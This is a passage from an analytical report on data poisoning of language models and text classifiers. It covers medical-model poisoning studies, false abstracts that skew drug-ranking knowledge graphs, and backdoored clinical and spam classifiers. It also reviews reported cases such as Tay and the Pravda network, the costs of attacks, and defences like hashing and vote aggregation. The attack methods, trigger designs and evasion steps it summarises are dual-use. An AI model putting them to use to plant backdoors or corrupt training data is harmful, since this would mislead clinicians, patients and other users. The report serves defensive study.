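Poisoning lowered some of GPT-4o's scores on medical tests, although Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that it barely affected them. The drug attack lowered the model's PubMedQA score from 67.7% to 61.2%, and the vaccine attack lowered its MedMCQA score from 73.6% to 69.9%. Both drops are about three standard errors or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Other scores changed little. After training on unnecessary scans, for example, the model scored 81.5% on MedQA, compared with 80.2% after normal training. A hospital would struggle to use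 a drop in scores as a warning, because it would have no clean copy of the same model for comparison.

These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Their effect grew as harmful answers replaced normal ones in the training data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were harmful. A single dishonest annotator could hardly supply that much, so the experiment more closely matches an attack by someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download.

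The poisoned models also had no trigger and gave bad advice to most patients, so a hospital that asked about vaccination for 20 test patients would notice if it knew what answers to expect. It might not know, because even unpoisoned models disagreed widely. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, and Llama 2 70B recommended it for only 8%.

### One false abstract among millions

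Attackers can also target literature mining. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies software that extracts links between drugs, genes and diseases from medical abstracts and collects them in a knowledge graph. A second model learns from the graph and ranks drugs by how relevant they seem to a disease. Because that model trains on the links, a false paper counts as data poisoning here even under NIST's narrow definition.

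The researchers built a graph of 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases from 3,818,528 papers. They first added a single false link between a drug and a disease, without writing any paper. The share of drugs that ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. A large graph gives little protection because most possible drug-disease pairs have no link, so there may be nothing to contradict the false one.

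The researchers then used ChatGPT and a biomedical language model to write false abstracts that would produce such links. Adding one false abstract per pair moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Rare and newly introduced drugs were easier to promote, just as rare words were easier to poison in the word-counting filter. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, which they attribute to the higher quality of reviewed work.

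Human readers could not easily tell the false abstracts from real ones, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed a strict check by GPT-4. A filter that removed suspicious links from the graph worked better at its strictest setting, but it also removed many true links and made the rankings less useful.

Yang, Xu and colleagues added the abstracts to their own copy of the literature and did not submit any to a journal or preprint server. They name companies that use knowledge graphs in drug discovery, so such an attack is realistic. The most likely harm is wasted research, because a highly ranked drug would still go through laboratory work and clinical trials before doctors prescribed it. Patients would be in more direct danger if a doctor's question-answering tool used the same rankings. False papers could also weaken the check that Alber and colleagues designed, because it relies on BIOS,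 a knowledge graph built from PubMed papers and abstracts.

### Editing a model's weights directly

Some medical studies reach a similar result without poisoned data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false facts, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. They tested 1,025 false facts, and the model repeated them even when the researchers reworded the question. Das and colleagues tried the same kind of editing on BioGPT as a separate attack.

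Han and colleagues distinguish their method from data poisoning. Someone who edits a model needs access to its files but not to its training data, so inspecting that data would not reveal the edit. A hospital that downloads a model faces both dangers, so it has to know who has handled the files and what data the model was trained on.

### Backdoors in clinical classifiers

All of these studies measured what models wrote or how they ranked drugs. None followed patients, so none shows that poisoning would change a diagnosis or injure a patient. Most tested generated answers, which a doctor can read and question. A classifier gives only a label or a score, and software may act on it before anyone reads the text.

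*BadCLM* (2024) comes closest to testing a poisoned medical text classifier. It fine-tuned four clinical language models on MIMIC-III to predict in-hospital death from a patient's records, and built a backdoor into them. If a ward used such predictions to decide which patients to watch most closely, a falsely low risk score could leave a very ill patient with too little attention.

The attack in *BadCLM* also manipulates attention, the mechanism that weighs how relevant words are to one another, so it is better suited to someone who trains and publishes a model than to someone who can only add records. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into a patient's notes, which staff normally write.

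### From a wrong label to delayed care

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to sort messages patients send through its website. "Urgent" messages go to an on-call nurse within an hour, and "routine" ones wait until the next working day. The clinic retrains the classifier on past messages that a contractor labelled. A dishonest employee of the contractor marks every message about a newly approved blood thinner as routine. Because the drug is new, the training data contains few correct labels to outweigh the false ones.

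At six on a Friday evening, a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since the morning, that her stools have turned black and that she is still taking the drug. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and a clean classifier would have labelled the message urgent. The poisoned one labels it routine because the drug's name is its trigger. A nurse opens the message at eleven on Monday morning, 65 hours after the patient sent it.

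Several people and checks could shorten the delay:

- The website could tell anyone with signs of bleeding to telephone at once, which helps if the patient recognises black stools as such a sign.
- A fixed rule, separate from the model, could send every message that mentions black stools to the nurse. It would miss a patient who described them in other words.
- The on-call nurse could skim the routine messages before the weekend, but a busy nurse may have no time for those that the software has put last.
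- A pharmacist could ask what else the patient takes when she comes in on Saturday for an indigestion remedy, and send her to hospital.
- A laboratory could telephone the on-call doctor if a blood test that she had already booked showed a low red-cell count.

If all of these fail, the patient may collapse at home, and emergency doctors will treat a much larger blood loss than they would have on Friday. Even on Monday, the nurse could be misled if the same base model drafts a reassuring reply for the clinic.

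Any of these people might save the patient without discovering that the model was poisoned, because one mislabelled message looks like an ordinary mistake. To detect the poisoning, the clinic's safety officer would have to compare several delayed cases and notice that they all mention the same drug.

Goh and colleagues recommend testing a model on triage cases that resemble a department's own patients before using it. In this example, the test would catch the fault only if one of the cases mentioned the new blood thinner. The clinic could improve the test by running a clearly urgent message through the model once for each drug its doctors prescribe, changing only the drug's name. If the label changed to "routine" for a single drug, the clinic would have found the fault before any patient wrote in.

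## Has anyone poisoned a text system in use?

No published account appears to show the full sequence imagined in the last two sections, in which an attacker poisons a working text classifier, the classifier mislabels the inputs the attacker chose, and someone is harmed. But people have tried to poison text systems. Governments have also influenced language models through text they published for other reasons, and some famous stories about poisoning may be about something else.

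The table puts the cases with the strongest evidence first.

| Case | Did someone alter the training data? | Was it deliberate? | Did the model change? | Did anyone come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–2018 | Spammers sent false reports; Google hasn't said how many it trained on | Yes | Unknown | None reported |
| State media in web text | Yes | Governments meant to influence readers, probably not models | Very likely | Not measured |
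| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Possibly | Yes | Unclear; some of it was repetition | People read abusive posts |
| The Pravda network | Plausible but unproven | Probably | Not shown; chatbots do retrieve its pages | Not measured |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Not measured | None reported |

### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018), who fought abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

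This is the clearest known case of people trying to poison a text classifier in use. The labels were false, and the spammers had an obvious motive. But Bursztein doesn't say whether the filter changed or whether any extra spam reached an inbox. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so it could still have stopped the spam even if one classifier had learned from the false reports.

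The spammers may have kept going because the false reports worked, or because filing them took almost no effort once they had the accounts. Outsiders can't tell which, since the only evidence is one company's summary of events almost nine years ago. A company also has more reason to publicise attacks it noticed than attacks that succeeded.

Bursztein also counts it as poisoning when people use feedback tools against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. He also shows a black-market advertisement about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Bad ratings can hurt an app even if no model trains on them, so these examples show that people will abuse feedback, but not that they poisoned a model.

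### Tay, the chatbot that repeated its users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging services. Users soon got it to praise Hitler and abuse feminists. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Researchers still use Tay as an example of poisoned training data, as in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025).

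Some of Tay's posts did not come from learning. CNNMoney (2016) reported that a user could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. Hateful posts made this way copied the user's words, and Tay could have responded normally to the next person. Other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, which may also have affected only that conversation.

Tay was poisoned only if hateful conversations with some users changed what it said to others. CNNMoney described a bot that picked up new language as people talked to it, so this may have happened. A screenshot of an offensive tweet can't confirm this, because the words could have come from an instruction, the conversation or something Tay had learned earlier. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, which fits the repeat command at least as well as poisoned learning. A better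 test would have been to ask Tay the same neutral questions from new accounts before and after the attack, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Government news in the training data

The best evidence that outsiders' text has changed commercial language models concerns ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long matching passages and found them in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

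To find out whether commercial models had been trained on this material, the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found much higher rates in newer models.

Waight and colleagues also trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese text, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect on a model trained on more Chinese text. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but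 the scripted articles had the strongest effect.

For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. Waight and colleagues had nine annotators blindly compare answers to questions about China, and the answers in Chinese were more favourable than those in English in 75.3% of cases. This difference could also arise if Chinese text written without state involvement is more favourable to China than English text is. The researchers acknowledge that the result of each of their six studies could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

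They call this influence "conceptually similar" to data poisoning, but believe that it has so far been unintentional. It therefore doesn't meet this report's definition of poisoning, which has to be deliberate, but it does show that a government could exert the same influence on purpose. The opportunity is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched the FineWeb datasets for articles from state media and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

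### Did the Pravda network reach the models or just the search results?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year, but The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, inferred that the articles were meant for machines. It named the tactic "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, it wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

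Stronger evidence of intent emerged in 2026, though it concerns a different organisation. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. One plan was to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The firm also proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia. The plans show what the firm wanted to do, or at least what it told its clients it could do, but they don't show that any model changed.

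NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the best-known test of the Pravda network. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of their answers, debunked it in about 48%, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

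Many people took this as evidence of poisoned training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* stated as fact that the articles had entered the training data of major chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and flooding both search results and web crawlers. Their test could not show whether a chatbot's answer came from its training data or from a web search.

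Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, argued that chatbots mostly repeat these claims when they can find little else on the subject, a gap that search researchers call a data void. The team asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. All 34 citations were in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories, and none were in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

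They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. The last two practices would have raised NewsGuard's figure, which helps to explain why the results differ so much. A third of answers to obscure questions can be wrong even if most people who ask about Ukraine never see a Pravda story.

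But these results don't rule out poisoned training data. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect answers to all kinds of questions. The poisoning research described earlier suggests otherwise, because false text has the most effect where little genuine text contradicts it. A data void in search results may also be a gap in the training data, so both explanations predict errors on obscure subjects.

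In the same study, Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, used pages it didn't cite, or agreed with a leading question. The researchers couldn't tell which because they used the chatbots' ordinary web pages. Asking each model the same questions with its search tool switched off would test this more directly.

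Later studies mostly support the view that chatbots retrieve this propaganda:

- The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of answers used its material in a way that could spread the propaganda, 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing the source, and 52% rejected the claim. OpenAI replied that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.
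- In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that the mainstream press had hardly covered.
- The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.
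- Web traffic is another sign of retrieval. In the last quarter of 2025, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, and Claude supplied almost 10% of the visits that the site News Pravda received through links, according to 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*.

The studies tested different questions, so their percentages don't show whether the problem is growing. Together, the studies show that chatbots retrieve Russian propaganda and sometimes repeat it without a warning. Under NIST's definition, this is indirect prompt injection or simply the use of a bad source, not data poisoning.

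Some of the network's articles may also have entered training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports excluding the network's domains because of this risk. But blocking domains may not keep out text that other sites copy. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

### Poisoning as protest

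In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain to recruit website owners to help damage language models. According to Futurism, they supply links that owners can hide in their pages. The links lead web crawlers to a nearly endless stream of code with logic errors. They write on the project's website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

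Poison Fountain is part of a broader protest movement. Many artists use Nightshade, a program that subtly alters pictures so that models learn the wrong things, and other activists propose flooding the web with misleading text. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, so it is closer to an availability attack than to the targeted errors that matter most for classifiers.

Defenders see poisoning as a way to protect their work from companies that take it without consent or payment. Commenters on the forum Hacker News add that crawlers download the same pages repeatedly, which raises the bandwidth bills of small sites. One compares poisoning to copy protection, since only companies that take data without paying for it would receive the poisoned version, so a developer could avoid all harm by asking first.

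That argument suits an artist who alters her own pictures better than Poison Fountain. Another commenter points out that the project's statement presents AI itself as the threat and doesn't offer developers a bargain. Its supporters must instead argue that slowing AI down is worth the damage. The member who spoke to The Register made this argument and added that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

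Critics worry that poisoning could harm people who never scraped anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoned information could reach models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks. A hospital that trains only on its own records would not ingest a protester's web page, but it could still inherit the damage from a base model, even though neither it nor its patients had any say in how the developer collected the text. Faulty code is a more direct danger, because a programmer could copy a model's mistake into software that other people depend on.

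Both sides may be overestimating the protesters' power. Futurism wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether companies could filter the material out. No published measurement appears to show that Poison Fountain has changed any model.

### A search for past attacks

Few researchers have looked systematically for poisoning that has already happened. Carlini and colleagues did, as part of their work on lapsed web addresses. They searched two datasets of captioned pictures for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, as would happen if an attacker bought a domain and replaced its images.

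For the smaller dataset, CC3M, the original pictures were available for comparison. Among the domains with more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern, and its owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison turned up two more domains, but their owners had merely let the registration lapse and saved the pictures in a new format.

LAION-400M was harder to check, because about 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack unlikely, but a small one could have escaped. If ten of the domains had been malicious and the researchers had picked 3,000 at random, the chance of including even one would have been:

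1 − (1 − 10 / 4,200,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.7%

The search also covered only pictures and one method of attack. A similar search of text would have to deal with pages that change constantly for innocent reasons.

Other claims of real attacks are weaker. Lakera, an AI security company, lists a 2025 incident called "Basilisk Venom", in which hidden prompts in public code supposedly poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on it. The company attributes the finding to researchers but doesn't identify an attacker or a victim. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) explains that PoisonGPT, another frequently cited case, was a demonstration by researchers.

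Surveys don't supply the missing evidence. The security company Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. The survey mentioned earlier, in which 26% of security managers reported poisoning, relied on the managers' own accounts.

### What the lack of known cases can show

An absence of known cases is informative only if somebody would probably have noticed an attack. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has successfully backdoored a classifier in use. Let d be the chance that such an attack would have become public by now. After learning that no case is known, the person should revise the 50% to:

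0.5 × (1 − d) / [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5]

The answer is about 9% if d is 90%, which makes the silence reassuring, but it rises to about 47% if d is 10%, and then the silence is almost no evidence.

For a backdoor in a private classifier, d is probably low, because ordinary tests miss the trigger and outsiders can't search the training set. An operator that does find poison may delete it quietly to avoid alarming customers or showing other attackers what nearly worked. Even an open dataset is hard to search without knowing what the poison looks like. Waight and colleagues could trace state media because they had copies of the articles, which investigators wouldn't have for an unknown attacker's text.

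Attacks that damage a model's overall performance are easier to notice than those that affect only certain inputs, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that nobody has ruined a major commercial model than that nobody has made a targeted attack on one. The known cases are probably unrepresentative because they were easy to notice. Google could see a flood of false reports, and anyone could read Tay's tweets or visit a Pravda site. It would be harder to notice that a contractor had mislabelled 100 emails about one bank.

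Secrecy is not evidence that hidden attacks exist, either. Another reason for the short record may be that most attackers have easier options.

### Would a rational attacker choose poisoning?

An attacker who wants to get one message past a filter can usually disguise it. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus programs, and others that guarantee to repackage a file until the programs miss it. He also recalls a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several duplicate parts of an email, and filled an invisible part with the names of reputable websites to make the message look trustworthy to the filter. Such a trick takes effect with the next email, and the spammer can test it on their own account first.

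Someone who wants to influence a chatbot's answers can publish a page for it to find. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that in the Demos study, a Mistral model relied on one of the foundation's articles to support a false story about cryptocurrency mining by Ukrainian officials. By contrast, getting 250 poisoned comments into pretraining data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, according to the estimate given earlier.

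The ratings in this comparison are judgements for a typical outsider.

| | Disguising an input | Planting text for retrieval | Poisoning training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | Hours to weeks, until a search tool finds the page | Days for a filter that retrains often; months or more for a base model |
| Cost | Low, but recurs as filters improve | Low on obscure subjects, high on popular ones | Low for false reports, high for a web campaign |
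| Certainty | High; the attacker can often test first | Medium; the attacker can ask the chatbot | Low; the attacker can't test until the model is in use |
| Traceability | Medium; the message may lead to its sender | Medium; the page is public and the chatbot may cite it | Low on the web, higher for annotators and employees |

Poisoning becomes more attractive when the attacker can reuse it. Suppose disguising each phishing campaign costs $50, and a poisoning attack costs $5,000 and has a 30% chance of working. If it works, the attacker no longer needs the disguises. Poisoning then pays for itself after:

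5,000 / (0.3 × 50) ≈ 333 campaigns

At one campaign a day, the backdoor would have to survive 11 months of retraining. An employee who can already edit the training data would break even after only three campaigns if the attack cost $100 of their time and worked 90% of the time, though they would risk their job and prosecution.

Attackers sometimes can't use easier methods. They can't disguise a message that somebody else will write, such as a rival's bid or a stranger's request for urgent care, and planting a web page won't affect a classifier that never searches the web. In such cases, poisoning may be the only way to cause the error they want without breaking into the system that runs the model.

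It also suits attackers who can wait, or who would produce the text anyway. A spammer needs this week's messages to arrive, but a government may be content to influence models that developers train next year. If its news agencies already publish thousands of articles a day for human readers, getting some of them into training data takes almost no extra work.

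## Which defences work, and against which attackers?

A company that wants to know whether its classifier works will usually test it on labelled texts that it kept out of training. This is a poor way to find a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in a share f of all texts, the chance that a random test set of N texts doesn't contain it is:

(1 − f)^N

For a trigger in one of every 100,000 texts and a test set of 10,000, this comes to:

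(1 − 1 / 100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The company would need about 300,000 texts for a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, and one wrong label among 300,000 looks like an ordinary mistake. A larger test set doesn't help if the attacker hasn't yet used the trigger outside the training data. If the company draws its test set from the poisoned data, the triggered texts in it may carry the attacker's false labels, and the test will then count the model's wrong answers as right.

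Accuracy figures are of very little use for detecting backdoors. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) used false labels to put backdoors into BERT classifiers for three tasks, and the triggers worked more than 99.5% of the time. Yet accuracy stayed at 95.4% on film-review sentiment, rose from 84.3% to 84.4% on judging pairs of sentences, and fell from 99.4% to 99.2% on spam.

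Defenders have to protect the training data, change how they train, examine the finished model or limit the harm from a wrong label. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concludes that no defence it covers works against every text backdoor on every task, so the right choice depends on the likely attacker.

### Hashes and swapped files

Somebody who buys a lapsed domain can replace a file that a published dataset links to. Cryptographic hashes let downloaders detect the replacement. The publisher calculates each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and publishes it with the link. Anyone who downloads a file repeats the calculation and discards the file if the result differs.

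Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original copies of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would have excluded the other 1.8 million (62%), which had changed for reasons such as a website resizing or re-encoding them. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

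Hashes also protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. The researchers looked at the six most popular download programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six could verify the hashes. One of those two programs required the user to run the check separately.

Publishers of text can often avoid the problem by distributing a stored copy, but neither a stored copy nor a hash removes poison that was already in the text when they collected it.

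### Waiting before a snapshot becomes final

An edit to Wikipedia can get into a snapshot and stay there after other editors have reversed it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of vandalism left in it from about 50% to 10%.

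These percentages cover only vandalism that somebody eventually reversed, so the true share that remains after a day must be higher. Only trusted editors' changes should count during the wait, because otherwise an attacker could use the wait to delete accurate text.

Another option is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article's turn will come. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a badly timed edit would be about:

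1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%

An attacker with several accounts could weaken this protection by restoring the edit whenever somebody removed it. Both methods also depend on editors recognising the edit as harmful. They work less well on articles that few people watch, in languages with few moderators, and against plausible false statements.

Common Crawl has no moderators to remove malicious content, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust content only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. For text, this check would also discard accurate information that only one site has published, and a network of sites that repeat one another's articles could pass it.

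### Comments and machine rewriting

Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from a developer's filters, but the revised comments weren't significantly more likely to pass. The filters also don't check whether a comment is true, and one that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from a page's main text. Developers could remove all comments or apply stricter rules to them. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flag comments that have appeared since the previous crawl. The researchers didn't test these proposals in the study. Removing every comment would most reliably stop attacks made through comments, but it would also discard useful discussions and wouldn't affect an attacker who owns the page.

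Stricter default settings in WordPress could also protect much of the web, because the software ran on 85% of the pages with comment systems in one of the researchers' counts. But developers of language models can't make that change themselves.

Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed nearly all random character strings but kept about two thirds of the claims that one company was better than another. Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70.0% of the rewritten pages, although the trigger that accompanied them rarely did. Rewriting therefore tends to prevent a model from linking an odd trigger to the attacker's chosen behaviour, but the model can still learn the behaviour from the text that remains.

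An operator who trains a classifier can similarly translate each text into another language and back. Gupta and Krishna translated emails into French and back into English, both before training and when the filter was in use. The share of spam containing the trigger that got through fell from 99.9% to 19.4%, while the filter's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.7%. Their trigger was a meaningless string of letters. The method would probably be much less effective against a trigger such as a company's name, which would usually survive translation. It also requires good translation software, which some languages lack.

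### Removing suspicious examples

Poisoned text sometimes reads oddly, so an operator could sort the training data by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and review the most improbable examples. Gupta and Krishna tried this on about 60,000 sentences from film reviews. Only three of the 100 most improbable sentences contained the trigger. A reviewer would have had to read about 20,000 sentences to find 80% of the poisoned ones, because many unpoisoned sentences also had high perplexity.

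Gupta and Krishna also tested ONION, a tool that deletes improbable words from each text before the classifier reads it. On film reviews, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 28.3%, but accuracy fell from 95.3% to 59.5%, not much better than guessing between two labels. ONION's creators had reported better results. Gupta and Krishna attribute the difference to the creators' use of multi-word triggers, which fail if any one word is deleted.

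Other methods look for a suspicious relationship between a word and a label. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) pick out the oddest word in each training text and keep the words strongly associated with one label. They then remove a suspected trigger from the text and check whether a model trained on the poisoned data changes its answer. They report that this found every trigger in their tests and removed 95% of the poisoned examples. Because the method looks for individual words, it seems poorly suited to backdoors that respond to a theme or a writing style.

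An operator can also check the labels. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) train a second classifier without the dataset's labels, using only a few words that the operator associates with each category. They treat an example as unreliable if this classifier disagrees with its label. They report good results against triggers made of words, whole sentences and paraphrases. The method should work well against a dishonest annotator who assigns false labels, but clean-label poison would often pass because its labels are correct.

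Checking labels still forces attackers to use more poisoned examples. In Gupta and Krishna's sentiment experiment, a backdoor that worked every time needed fewer than 300 examples with false labels, compared with almost 3,000 correctly labelled ones. But when the researchers swapped words in the correctly labelled texts until a similar classifier misjudged them, they needed only about a fifth as many of these texts. An operator therefore can't assume that a clean-label attack will always need too many examples to go unnoticed.

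These methods may also perform worse against an attacker who has studied them than they do in the laboratory. In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) attacked several defences that have no mathematical guarantee, with attacks adapted to each one, and reported that such defences are easy to break.

### Training many models and counting their votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that doesn't need to recognise poisoned examples. The operator divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and gives every new text the label that most of the models predict. A formula assigns each example to a group based only on that example's content, so adding or deleting an example changes only one group and can affect only one model's vote.

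Suppose 50 models judge an email, and 40 vote "phishing" while 10 vote "legitimate". Each poisoned example can change at most one vote. After 14 poisoned examples, the result is at worst 26 to 24, and "phishing" still wins. After 15, the vote could be tied at 25 to 25.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens in a tie. Levine and Feizi number the labels, and the lower number wins. If "legitimate" has the lower number, 15 poisoned examples could overturn the result. If "phishing" does, it would take 16. In general, the number of added or deleted examples that can't change the answer is:

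(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, so the result in the example is 14 or 15. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, and the two may belong to different groups. Altering eight examples might therefore be enough to overturn the vote.

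The guarantee covers any method of choosing the poison, including clean-label attacks and attacks whose poisoned examples never contain the trigger. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). This condition is needed because the guarantee only ensures that poisoning can't change the answer those models would give.

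The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. With 50 models, the vote was right for 70.2% of test pictures, and for half of all test pictures it was certain to stay right despite nine added or deleted training examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the vote was certain to withstand only five such changes for half of the pictures. Using more models can help the vote withstand more poisoned examples, but only if each model is still accurate enough for the vote to be clear.

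The defence loses much less accuracy if an attacker can change labels but not the examples themselves. Each model can then train on all the photographs without their labels and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.0%, and half of the test pictures were still classified correctly despite 392 false labels in the training data. This version suits an operator who collects its own texts but pays strangers to label them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refined the method, extending the guarantee to about 3 to 5 percentage points more of the test pictures at the same accuracy.

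Gupta and Krishna tried the method on text. The table shows their results for the spam filter, along with results for the other defences they tested against the same attack.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary email | Triggered spam that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Delete odd words from incoming email | 65.8% | 21.5% |
| Translate into French and back | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Copy the label of the ten most similar training emails | 96.6% | 20.8% |
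| Vote among 5 models | 97.5% | 60.2% |
| Vote among 100 models | 95.5% | 12.9% |
| One model trained on the 100 models' answers | 96.7% | 11.8% |

The drop in accuracy from 99.4% to 95.5% means 4,500 errors in every 100,000 emails instead of 600. An operator would have to decide whether protection from a possible attack is worth thousands of certain errors. The last row shows an alternative in which the 100 models relabel the training data and a single new model learns from their labels. The new model was more accurate and runs much faster in use, but it lacks the guarantee because there are no longer any votes to count.

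The attack in this test probably used far more poisoned examples than the guarantee could cover, since 100 models can withstand 50 at most. The vote still stopped most of the attack, perhaps because each model saw only a few poisoned examples. Some of the remaining 12.9% may be ordinary mistakes by weaker models. Results varied by task. Copying the label of similar texts worked well for spam but cut accuracy on sentence pairs from 84.3% to 46.1%.

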